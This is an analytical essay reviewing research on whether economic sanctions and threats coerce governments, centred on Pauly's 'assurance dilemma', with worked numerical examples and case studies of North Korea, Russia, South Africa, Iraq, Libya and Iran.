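Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, followed leaders across many countries and years and found that those under economic pressure were more likely to lose office. He also argues that sanctions can't succeed unless they destabilise the leader, because a leader gives in when holding out threatens his job. If so, compliance and collapse would both come from weakening the leader's hold on office, and the coercer would have to weaken it enough to make him yield without bringing him down.

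Licht (2015) thinks earlier studies exaggerated how much sanctions destabilise leaders. Governments may threaten or sanction leaders who were already more likely to lose power, so some of them would have fallen anyway. After accounting for that prior risk and using better data on how leaders lost power, she finds a much smaller effect and concludes that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

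Both findings can be roughly right. Suppose that 10 leaders in 100 lose office in an ordinary year and that sanctions raise the number to 13. A researcher with enough data would find a real effect, even though 87 of the 100 would still be in power.

The risk also depends on the kind of regime. In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that, after accounting for how governments select their targets, sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through their own networks instead of a party or an army, more likely to fall. These rulers depend heavily on foreign aid and taxes on trade to pay their supporters. Sanctions had little effect on rulers backed by a dominant party or the military, who could raise other taxes and spend more on favours and repression.

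Drezner expects personalist rulers in particular to refuse to concede, because they are used to taking risks and surround themselves with people who agree with them. If he is right, they are the worst targets for a coercer that wants restraint without collapse, since they are also the rulers whom sanctions are most likely to topple. Democracies are much easier targets. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded against them 47 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent against autocracies. A democratic leader who loses office also usually leaves a working state behind.

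A leader's departure is a poor measure of collapse. In Hufbauer's view, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013 partly because of the economic misery that sanctions had caused. Rouhani went on to negotiate, and the Islamic Republic survived the change of president, whereas Biafra ceased to exist as a state when it lost its war.

The governments of at least seven of the eight targets that lost the most income in Pape's recount later lost power. War or invasion ended four of them (Biafra, Rhodesia, Cambodia and Panama), and a foreign-backed coup ended a fifth, in Iran. In Lesotho, South African raids accompanied the economic pressure, and in Nepal a domestic movement for democracy forced the king to give up power. Sanctions may have weakened several of these governments, but none is a clear case of collapse caused by sanctions alone.

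Coercion can severely harm a population while its government stays in control, so a coercer that watches only for the government's fall will miss this harm. Pape attributes the starvation of two million Biafrans to Nigeria's blockade and finds that their deaths had little effect on the war's outcome. Oechslin (2013), in *Targeting Autocrats*, observes that regimes under sanctions tend to adopt policies that greatly worsen the damage to their own people. Drezner adds that smuggling creates criminal networks that outlast the sanctions. He notes that eight of the ten most corrupt countries in a 2013 index had faced trade sanctions in the 1990s or bordered a country that did, though many of them might have been corrupt anyway.

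### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Within days the UN Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries to the country. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, but it did not restrict most of the wider economy until 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, seafood and textiles and limited imports of oil. By the end of 2017, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

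North Korea is a strong example for critics of gradualism. The early sanctions were too light to force a choice, and the arsenal grew between them. But a full embargo in 2006 was probably not possible, because China was North Korea's main trading partner, could veto any Security Council resolution, and did not want its neighbour to collapse, so the realistic alternative to gradual sanctions may have been weaker ones.

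After the heavier sanctions, Kim Jong Un did offer at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the main economic sanctions. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its existing weapons and other facilities. The sanctions may have made Kim willing to trade part of his programme, but nothing suggests he would have traded all of it.

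A year later, the government closed its own border against Covid-19, cutting off most of its remaining trade, and it survived that too. This suggests that it could withstand much more pressure than the Security Council had ever imposed. Ordinary people could withstand much less than the government could, and many had long been short of food.

In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. Russia then became a more important partner because it needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Twenty years after its first nuclear test, North Korea still has its weapons and the same ruling family.

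### Russia

The United States and the European Union first imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. They started with limited measures, largely because Europe had much more trade to lose than the United States. Later in 2014, Hufbauer judged the result a marginal failure, but noted that for the moment Russia's ambitions did not extend to the whole of Ukraine. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of the country in February 2022.

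The early sanctions may also have hardened the government. In a 2014 response to Hufbauer's essay, Eric Lorber argued that President Putin was compensating his associates for their losses with property taken from more liberal businessmen, and that this strengthened the hardliners around him. His account supports the case against gradualism, but it doesn't show that heavier sanctions in 2014 would have prevented the invasion.

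After the invasion, Western governments used both methods. Within days they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which was close to the full-strength approach. They moved much more slowly on energy, Russia's main source of export income. The EU did not ban most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil until December 2022, which gave Russia months to find other buyers. India, which had bought little Russian oil before the war, became one of the largest. By October 2025 the EU had adopted nineteen packages of sanctions, many meant partly to close gaps in earlier ones.

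Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022, compared with the 8.5 percent the International Monetary Fund had predicted that April, and grew again in 2023, helped by military spending. The most serious challenge to Putin's rule in those years, the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023, grew out of a feud over how to run the war. So the sanctions produced neither withdrawal nor collapse, although they probably worked as denial by making the war more expensive and some weapons harder to build.

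Russia is an imperfect test of gradual pressure, because the financial measures came at once while the energy measures came in steps. The demand to withdraw was also very large by then, since Putin had staked much of his authority on the war and withdrawing could have hurt him more than the sanctions did. He also could not be sure that withdrawing would end the sanctions, because the leading Western economies had said they would keep Russia's reserves frozen until it paid for the damage it had done to Ukraine.

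## The case that compliance must bring safety

Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat gives its target a choice only if stopping averts the harm. A guard who shouts "One more step and I shoot" implicitly promises not to shoot someone who stops. If he means to shoot either way, the person has no reason to stop. The same problem arises with Russia's frozen reserves, because Russia has no reason to comply for their sake if they will stay frozen whatever it does.

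Pauly thinks that scholars and officials have mostly taken for granted the promise that compliance will bring safety. When a threat fails, they tend to conclude that the target didn't believe it or thought it could bear the punishment, and they recommend a more believable or more severe threat. Pauly counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that American governments have published since 1987. Some threats come with no assurance at all. In 2003 a senior Bush administration official said the lesson Iran should draw from the invasion of Iraq was "Take a number," which gave Iran no way to avoid being next.

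### How often threats succeed

The three success rates for American threats come from different studies. The lowest, 18 percent, is from *Force Without War*, a 1978 book by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan. The 29 percent is from George and Simons, and matches their two clear successes (Laos and Cuba) out of seven cases. The 31 percent is from Robert Art's 2003 work and depends on a generous definition of success. Cebul and colleagues note that the book Art produced with Patrick Cronin that year found no complete success in 15 prominent cases.

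Other coercers do little better. Pauly cites an average success rate of 35 percent across the major studies of coercion, and 36 percent for coercers that have larger military budgets than their targets. The 36 percent comes from Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), which describes 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded a material change from another and threatened force.

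Sechser's collection includes insincere threats. Some were bluffs. Others came from leaders who may have planned to attack whatever the target did, as some scholars believe of the United States and Iraq in 2003. In July 1914, Austria made its demands on Serbia harsh enough that Serbia would refuse. Sechser keeps such cases because the target often could not tell at the time that the threat was insincere. That choice is sensible, but it means that a coercer who makes a limited demand and really intends to stop might succeed more than 36 percent of the time.

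Pauly finds a much higher success rate for threats over nuclear programmes, with 15 successes in 21 attempts, or 71 percent. Miller found that American sanctions stopped only 3 of 22 programmes already under way. Much of the difference arises because Pauly includes military threats and coercers other than the United States, and counts any concession as a success, even a temporary one. North Korea's concessions between 1994 and 2003 count as a success, although it tested a weapon in 2006.

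Pauly doesn't treat the 71 percent failure rate as evidence for his theory. Weak threats, excessive demands and unbelievable promises could each produce a high rate, so the argument about assurance has to rest on how targets decide.

### Why a coercer might punish a target that complied

Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has given in, even though punishment usually hurts the coercer too and would seem to serve no purpose by then.

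The coercer may never have meant to keep its promise. Negotiations can hide preparations for war. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided to fight. The coercer may also want to make an example of the target. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted to discourage other hostage-takers.

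A sincere coercer can also end up punishing a target that complied, often because it has attached the same punishment to several demands. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and in return the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Iran had done what the deal required but lost the benefit because of a different dispute. Schelling's vague threats of anger similarly stopped working at home once one of his children pointed out that he was already angry.

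Targets also often face several coercers, and a deal with one may not bind the others. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York, and agreed to let it leave. France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and felt cheated. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. The same problem can arise within one government. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift some of the sanctions on Russia, so a Russian government that satisfied the president might still have had to satisfy Congress.

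Finally, a concession can reveal wrongdoing that the coercer did not know about. A government that hands over a secret laboratory may convince the coercer that there are others. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this problem the "cheater's dilemma." Even an honest coercer can't fully solve it, because it doesn't know how it will react to a discovery it hasn't made yet.

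### How a stronger threat can weaken the promise

Pauly's assurance dilemma is that many of the steps that make a threat more believable also make these problems worse. A coercer may recruit allies who want more from the target than it does, or move an army to the border and appear ready to invade even if the target complies. It may also persuade its legislature to pass sanctions that the executive cannot later lift alone.

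In the earlier numerical example, the punishment *S* is 100 and the loss from complying, *c*, is 30. The target complies because it sees a 0.7 chance of punishment if it refuses (*p*) and only a 0.1 chance if it complies (*q*).

The coercer then builds up its forces and brings in an ally that hates the target. The threat becomes more believable, and *p* rises to 0.9. But the target now suspects that an attack will come even if it complies, and *q* rises to 0.7. Complying would reduce its expected loss from an attack by only (0.9 − 0.7) × 100 = 20, less than the 30 it would lose by making the concession, so it refuses despite the more believable threat. In total, it expects to lose 90 by refusing and 30 + 70 = 100 by complying.

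If trust had fallen less and *q* had risen only to 0.3, the gap would still have been 0.6, and the target would have complied as before. Nobody has measured how far *q* moves with *p* in a real crisis, so the example shows that a stronger threat can backfire, not that it usually does.

The dilemma also matters when the target complies. With a survival limit of 80, a punishment of 100 makes the target collapse. A target that cared only about surviving would still comply, because its chance of collapse would be 70 percent if it complied and 90 percent if it refused. The coercer would get the restraint it asked for but would probably still destroy the target.

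Targets don't need a perfect promise of safety to comply. Pauly describes giving in as a gamble and expects targets to accept a larger risk of betrayal when the threatened punishment is worse. He also thinks they worry more about immediate betrayal than about betrayal years later. A government may accept a deal that a future president could break, but it gains little from one that won't lift the sanctions at all.

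### Lowering the risk of complying

A coercer could make its promise more believable by softening its threat, but the target might then doubt the threat and refuse to comply. Pauly instead recommends three methods that aim to lower *q* without changing *p*.

One way to assure a target that compliance will bring safety is to give each demand its own punishment. A coercer might tie an oil embargo to a nuclear programme and a travel ban to human rights, then lift the embargo when the programme stops. Interest groups at home may object to losing leverage over the issues they care about. A coercer that planned to attack anyway would have less reason to risk their opposition, so separating the demands is also some evidence of sincerity.

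Separating demands weakens the threat behind each one if the coercer must divide the punishment between them. If a punishment worth 100 is split into two worth 50, then with the original probabilities, complying with one demand reduces the target's expected punishment by (0.7 − 0.1) × 50 = 30, which no longer exceeds the loss of 30 from complying. Separation therefore works best when the coercer has pressure to spare or when the target loses little by meeting each demand.

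Another method is to control spoilers, meaning actors who want more from the target than the coercer does and can punish it themselves. The coercer can pay them, win them over or keep them out of secret talks. Pauly thinks even temporary exclusion helps, because spoilers can prevent a bargain more easily than they can undo one. Allies who want less than the coercer does don't endanger the deal.

The coercer can also show the target the evidence it already has, as the United States and Britain did with Libya. A suspect has less to fear from confessing once the police have shown him their evidence. But this method can also encourage concealment. Pauly observes that a clever suspect admits only what the interrogators already know, and a government that has seen the coercer's evidence has a good idea of what it can keep hiding.

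### Power and a reputation for restraint

A state that would probably win a war has less to fear from starting one, so its threats are easier to believe. Cebul and colleagues argue that the same strength makes its promises harder to believe, because it can make another demand at little risk. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, which gave both a reason to stop making demands after a deal. A weak state that gives in to the United States has no comparable protection.

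They think that powerful states can partly make up for this by earning a reputation for restraint, which requires keeping their bargains and not making new demands of those who comply. A state with that reputation would lose something valuable if it broke its word, and its record suggests that its aims are limited. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who did not annex Austrian territory after defeating Austria and later tied Germany into a series of treaties to reassure its neighbours. Keeping promises shouldn't make a state's threats less believable, so this remedy may avoid the assurance dilemma.

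An online survey in March 2018 tested these ideas on 1,028 Americans, chosen to be nationally representative. Each respondent played a policy adviser in a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. Experts in the scenario said this meant provocations against nearby American forces.

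The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to act against American forces after a refusal and after a concession. They also chose among four responses to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs.

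| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As predicted, Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable. A good record made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents an estimated 13 percent less willing to resist.

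Overall, respondents were still less willing to resist a stronger China, because power added more to the credibility of its threat than it took from the credibility of its promise. Cebul and colleagues suggest this was because the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out the threat, which left plenty of room for belief in it to grow. More power might backfire for a coercer whose threats everyone already believes. The American position they set out to explain is close to that, but the experiment did not test such a case.

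### What answers from Americans can show about governments

Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the changes they made probably caused the differences in the table. It is less certain that belief in the promise reduced resistance. The researchers didn't vary that belief directly, and a respondent who distrusts China in general might both doubt its promises and want to resist it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden causes.

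The effects are also modest. China's record with Vietnam shifted respondents' willingness to resist by about a quarter of a standard deviation and explained less than 2 percent of the variation in their answers.

Cebul and colleagues argue that officials think further ahead than ordinary citizens, so officials should share any worry about future behaviour found among the public. They found similar results in a smaller group of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. This is a fair reason to expect the effects to run in the same direction for governments, but not to be the same size.

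The respondents also had nothing to lose. They were from the world's strongest military power, and the demand concerned small islands that another country administers. A dictator who thinks giving in could get him killed may care far more about the promise. The scenario also gave respondents one clear precedent, while real records are mixed. For instance, another government could draw more than one lesson from how the United States treated Qaddafi.

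The study is good evidence that people can judge a threat and a promise separately, and that both judgments affect whether they would give in. Finding out how much those judgments matter in practice requires the records of governments that faced real threats.

### Refusing now to prevent later demands

A target may refuse a demand even when it trusts the coercer not to punish it over that demand if it complies. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states resist in order to build a reputation for toughness that will discourage later demands. A coercer could make up for the damage to the target's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return. But he thinks strong coercers are especially likely to underestimate that damage and so offer too little.

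His main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack and, according to Sechser, asked Finland for a naval base, islands and a new border. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded in November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, and the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Finland's refusal fits more than one theory. Its leaders may have hoped that resistance would discourage Stalin from asking for more, as Sechser argues. Or they may have thought he would take what he wanted whatever they did, which is closer to the explanation Cebul and colleagues prefer.

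The decision rule can separate the two ideas. With the original numbers, the target expects to lose 40 by complying and 70 by refusing. Suppose it would lose another 80 if a later demand came, and that this demand is 50 percent likely if it gives in now but 10 percent likely if it resists. The expected losses become 40 + 40 = 80 for complying and 70 + 8 = 78 for refusing, so the target refuses, even though it still sees only a 0.1 chance of punishment over the present demand.

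If the later demand is 50 percent likely either way, the totals are 80 for complying and 110 for refusing, so the target complies. A later demand that is equally likely in both cases doesn't affect the choice. The explanation of Cebul and colleagues, then, works only if giving in does little to reduce the punishment the target expects, so that *p* and *q* are close. Sechser's explanation requires the target to believe that resisting will change how others treat it later.

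The best evidence would be what leaders said to one another before deciding whether to give in. It would support Pauly and Cebul if leaders argued that the sanctions would stay whatever they did, and Sechser if they argued that giving in would invite the next demand. Secret deals could provide another test. A target that mainly fears looking weak to other countries should be much readier to give in privately, but secrecy does little for a target that expects the coercer to punish it anyway.

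The China survey can't show which theory is right, because a China that kept its deal with Vietnam seems both safer to give in to and less likely to make new demands, so both theories predict less resistance. According to Cebul and colleagues, a later study by Sechser found that targets resist more when the coercer is nearby, has attacked them before or can send its forces far from home. Those findings also fit both theories. A better experiment would keep the risk of punishment after compliance fixed and tell only some participants that resistance would discourage later demands.

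Strong coercers may also fail because they demand too much. In Sechser's bargaining model, a more powerful coercer tends to demand more and accept a greater risk of refusal. The target may then refuse because the demand is too large, even if it believes the coercer's promises. Comparing strong and weak coercers to test the importance of assurance therefore requires demands of similar size. The China survey met this requirement by keeping the demand the same for everyone.

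### When the threat is too weak

Those who put threats first can accept all of this and still argue that a promise is useless without a believable threat. Suppose *S* is 100 and *c* is 30. A target that fully trusts the promise, and so sees no chance of punishment after complying, will still refuse if it sees only a 0.2 chance of punishment after refusing, because 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30.

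American threats may have this weakness more often than the country's strength suggests. Cebul and colleagues describe an argument by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain that the United States can use force with so little sacrifice that targets learn little from its threats about how much it cares. A target may expect the United States to bomb for a few days and then lose interest. On this view, the United States should show its resolve by taking steps that require more sacrifice, but these are often the steps that Pauly fears will weaken the promise.

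The bluffs in Sechser's collection of threats support this reply, and so does the China survey, in which the more powerful coercer met less resistance even though it was harder to trust. But George objects to analysts who infer that a threat was weak because it failed. His objection applies here, and equally to analysts who infer from failure that a promise was unbelievable.

Pauly himself describes a case where a threat worked without much of a promise. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, though Washington had not tried to assure it beforehand. Iran's leaders apparently feared the threat enough to make a partial concession before they knew what they would get for it, and only then began looking for assurances.

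## What four nuclear programmes show

South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran all worked on nuclear weapons, and each defied foreign pressure at some times and gave way at others. Comparing the same government at different times is a useful test because much that differs between countries stays roughly the same within one. If the size of the demand matters most, a government should give way when the demand shrinks. If gradual pressure increases resistance, a government should resist more the longer the pressure lasts. If assurance matters most, a government should give way once it expects compliance to bring relief, even if the threat is no worse.

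Pauly tests his theory of assurance on these four countries. His evidence is best for Iraq, where American forces captured Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers, and for South Africa, where he could use the apartheid government's own papers. For Libya and Iran he had to rely more on officials from the countries applying the pressure.

### South Africa

In 1975 South Africa became the first country to face American sanctions over the spread of nuclear weapons. The Ford administration also cut off fuel for a South African research reactor and refused to refund what the country had already paid. The United States wanted South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspection by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

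South Africa had not yet built a bomb, so signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have meant giving up a planned deterrent but not losing its government. However, other countries also wanted it to end apartheid, which would have ended white minority rule, and the two demands became hard to separate. In June 1977 the IAEA's board condemned apartheid and gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, which had less nuclear technology.

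That August the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Carter administration threatened serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel for a power station. South Africa cancelled a planned trial of a device without its nuclear core and promised that it did not intend to build weapons, but then decided to build them. Andre Buys, who later led the government's work on nuclear strategy, explained the decision: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

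South Africa's cancelled nuclear test fits the case for limited demands. President Carter had written on a memo that he wanted no test, and that South Africa could lie about its plans to save face. South Africa agreed, and lost little by cancelling the test. But it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although signing would not have brought down the government either. Its officials had concluded that the sanctions were really about apartheid and would continue whether or not they signed.

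The pressure then rose in steps. In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo, and in 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspections. South Africa finished its first device by the end of 1979. By 1985 foreign lenders were calling in their loans and the economy was growing more slowly than the population, but a cabinet committee reviewed the programme and kept its plan for seven weapons.

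South Africa's leaders knew the sanctions hurt, which counts against the criticism that the country got used to gradual pressure. They doubted that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would end the sanctions, and American politics gave them good reason. President Reagan tried to separate the nuclear demand from the demand for political reform, telling South Africa's foreign minister in 1981 that he was no advocate of majority rule. But he also stopped pressing hard on the treaty, so South Africa never faced a firm nuclear demand without the political one. In 1986 Congress overrode his veto and imposed sanctions that covered both issues. An American ambassador warned South Africa that year that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

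Some of the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. In a 1987 letter, South Africa told the IAEA that it could not be expected to sign while the world was punishing it. But a government committee had already decided to drag out the talks and, if possible, derail them, so the letter may have been an excuse and is weaker evidence than what officials said to one another.

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon decided to end apartheid and dismantle the country's six nuclear bombs. His government took them apart in secret, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and admitted only in March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

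South Africa's reasons are still disputed. De Klerk told officials that both changes were necessary to end the country's isolation. Pauly gives more weight to the fear of leaving the bombs to a Black-majority government. South Africa was also safer by then, because Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola. Pauly also mentions the Soviet collapse, but that came two years after de Klerk's decision.

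Sanctions probably did more to end apartheid than to end the weapons programme. When de Klerk visited the White House in 1990, President George H. W. Bush listed five conditions for lifting the main American sanctions, including freeing political prisoners and unbanning political parties. None concerned nuclear weapons. Giving up the bombs was therefore neither strictly necessary nor enough to end those sanctions, which makes the other motives more plausible.

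South Africa also suggests that governments may sometimes accept demands that would end their rule. White minority rule ended with the 1994 election, but de Klerk served for two more years as a deputy president, and the state kept working. Leaders may give up power more readily if they expect to be safe afterwards.

### Iraq

Iraq came under heavy pressure all at once. The Security Council cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and kept the sanctions in place after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out. In April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq risked another war if it refused. The Council could lift the sanctions in return for compliance, but its members disagreed about how. France and Russia were willing to lift them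 bit by bit, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

Giving up the weapons would not have brought down Hussein's government, and bombing had already destroyed much of the nuclear programme. Hussein first ordered his scientists to resume enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235, the form that can fuel a reactor or a bomb). When he realised this could restart the war, he let inspectors in and had officials secretly destroy the remaining weapons and many of the records. The pressure did produce restraint, but Iraq could not prove it without the destroyed records.

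Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. The advice made some sense, because declaring more might have given the United States a reason to attack and made it harder for France and Russia to argue for lifting the sanctions.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Iraq saw a 40 percent chance that the sanctions would end if it kept its secrets, 20 percent if it confessed to everything, and 5 percent if inspectors caught it hiding something. It would do better to hide as long as it thought the chance of getting caught was below about 57 percent.

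In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and started talking to inspectors, which made it almost certain that Iraq would be caught. As we would expect from the example, Iraq then moved boxes of documents to a chicken farm that Kamil owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to confess while saving face. At the time, however, Western governments took the documents as proof of how well Iraq could deceive them, so the confession reduced their trust in Iraq.

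The United States also made clear that disarmament might not be enough. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and in October Congress made Hussein's removal official American policy. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

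Hussein's private remarks are strong evidence that assurance mattered. As early as August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and not received even a piece of bread in return. In 1998 he told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He had little reason to mislead them about that, since they were helping him decide what to do.

The evidence is clearest for the years before 1997. Once the United States openly sought Hussein's removal, he may have refused to comply either because he did not believe its promises or because he could not survive its demands.

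In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Hussein let inspectors back in. Pauly accepts that his theory can't explain this, since American promises had become no more believable. The heavier threat explains it better, although Hussein had almost nothing left to hide. The United States invaded in March 2003, and his government collapsed. Iraq had gone about twelve years without rebuilding its weapons programmes, and the main relief it received was permission to sell some oil for food and medicine.

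### Libya

Muammar Qaddafi ruled Libya from 1969 to 2011, which makes it easier to see how he responded when the demands on him changed. In the 1980s the United States cut off most trade with Libya. After Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub in 1986, the United States bombed Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. American officials wanted to bring down his government, and he kept looking for nuclear technology. In 1988 Libya bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and in 1992 the UN imposed sanctions.

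In 1998 the United States and Britain narrowed their demands, offering to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 and began secret talks the following month. But after the attacks of September 2001 it paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium.

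Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), attribute Libya's eventual disarmament to how well the coercers balanced proportion, reciprocity and credibility. Proportion means demanding only what the available pressure could plausibly achieve, such as a change of policy rather than of government. Reciprocity means that each side understands what it will get for what it gives, and that the coercer offers neither too little too late nor too much too soon. Credibility means that the target expects to suffer if it refuses.

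Their framework also considers the target's economy and its elites, who may push a leader to comply or protect him from the pressure. In the 1980s, US policy toward Libya had force but little proportion or reciprocity, and few allies joined the American sanctions. UN sanctions brought partial results in the 1990s. By 2003 all three elements were in place, and Libya badly needed foreign investment because it was producing about half as much oil as at its 1970s peak.

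The final round of talks began in March 2003, after Qaddafi's son Seif contacted British intelligence. Libya conceded little until October, when American and British agents intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts. They told Libya privately instead of announcing the discovery, and Libya let experts visit. In November the Americans and British gave Libyan officials a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the man who ran it. During the experts' second visit, Libya handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions over the next few years and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

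President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its programme. Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Hussein. But Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme before the capture, which nearly ruined the deal. Qaddafi wanted to postpone the announcement because he feared the United States would come for him next. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had to reassure him in a half-hour phone call.

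Fear of invasion may still have brought Qaddafi to the talks, even if it could not get him to finish them. Supporters of the agreement point out that Libya made its approach before the Iraq war began, but by then American troops had been gathering near Iraq for months and war was widely expected.

Jentleson and Whytock explain the whole history better than Pauly does. Their idea of proportion covers the American wish to bring down Qaddafi, which Pauly agrees was the main obstacle until 1998. Pauly's theory is more useful for the last nine months, because it explains why Libya admitted things only after learning that the other side already knew.

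Even in Libya's case, the evidence fits two explanations. Seif Qaddafi said the discreet handling of the ship reassured his father that the United States and Britain were not looking for an excuse to attack. But catching Libya in the act also made the threat more serious, and Libya might have confessed for that reason. The agreement also brought rewards such as diplomatic recognition and trade, so it cannot show whether ending the punishment would have been enough.

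### After Qaddafi's fall

In 2011 Qaddafi's forces attacked a popular uprising. The United States, Britain and their allies bombed those forces to protect civilians, and rebels killed Qaddafi in October. In 2006 Britain had promised in writing not to use force against Libya's political independence.

Pauly read the memoirs of American officials who debated intervening in Libya and found that the 2003 agreement had hardly come up. President Obama recalls a few younger staff members worrying that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The officials were thinking about a possible massacre, not about punishing Libya for its old programme. But a government deciding whether to disarm cares whether it will be attacked, whatever the reason.

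Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi in March 2011 for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West, and North Korea called the bargain a way of disarming a country before invading it. But keeping the programme might not have saved Qaddafi, because Libya had struggled with the technology for decades and might not have had a working bomb by 2011.

His fall made later assurances harder to believe but did not make them worthless. Four years later Iran accepted limits on its own programme.

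### Iran

As part of its partial retreat in 2003, Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain. That arrangement broke down in 2005. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which Iran's leaders considered a national right, and imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2012 the United States and the European Union added much heavier restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks.

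The 2015 agreement required less of Iran. The country could keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67 percent uranium-235, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. It also accepted stricter inspections. In return it got relief from sanctions over its nuclear programme, while American sanctions over its missiles and support for armed groups stayed in place.

In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, Pauly attributes the agreement with Iran to greater assurance. The Obama administration separated the nuclear demand from its other complaints, Congress passed a law that limited its own role in sanctions relief, and Israel decided not to attack Iran alone. Iran began to bargain seriously only after the danger of an Israeli attack had faded, which weakens the case that the threat of force was decisive.

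But at about the same time, sanctions were doing more damage, Iranians elected a president who wanted to negotiate, and the United States accepted some enrichment. Supporters of limited demands can cite the agreement as evidence as easily as Pauly can, and so can those who favour heavy economic pressure, since even Pauly thinks severe sanctions were necessary.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. He restored the American sanctions and demanded much more, including an end to enrichment and limits on missiles. Pauly argues that these sanctions were as painful as those before 2015, so pain alone could not have produced the agreement. The inference is fair, but the larger demands could explain Iran's refusal just as well as the broken promise. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then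 began to exceed them.

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent. *What does Iran want from talks with the US?* (Ricci, 2026) describes what followed. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, days before another round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Inspectors had last seen Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 10 June. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, and Iran responded by suspending all cooperation with the IAEA.

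Talks resumed in February 2026 with a large American force nearby. Reuters reported in *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative* that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. Iran wanted an end to sanctions and recognition of its right to enrich. Trump's envoy said the president was curious why Iran had not "capitulated".

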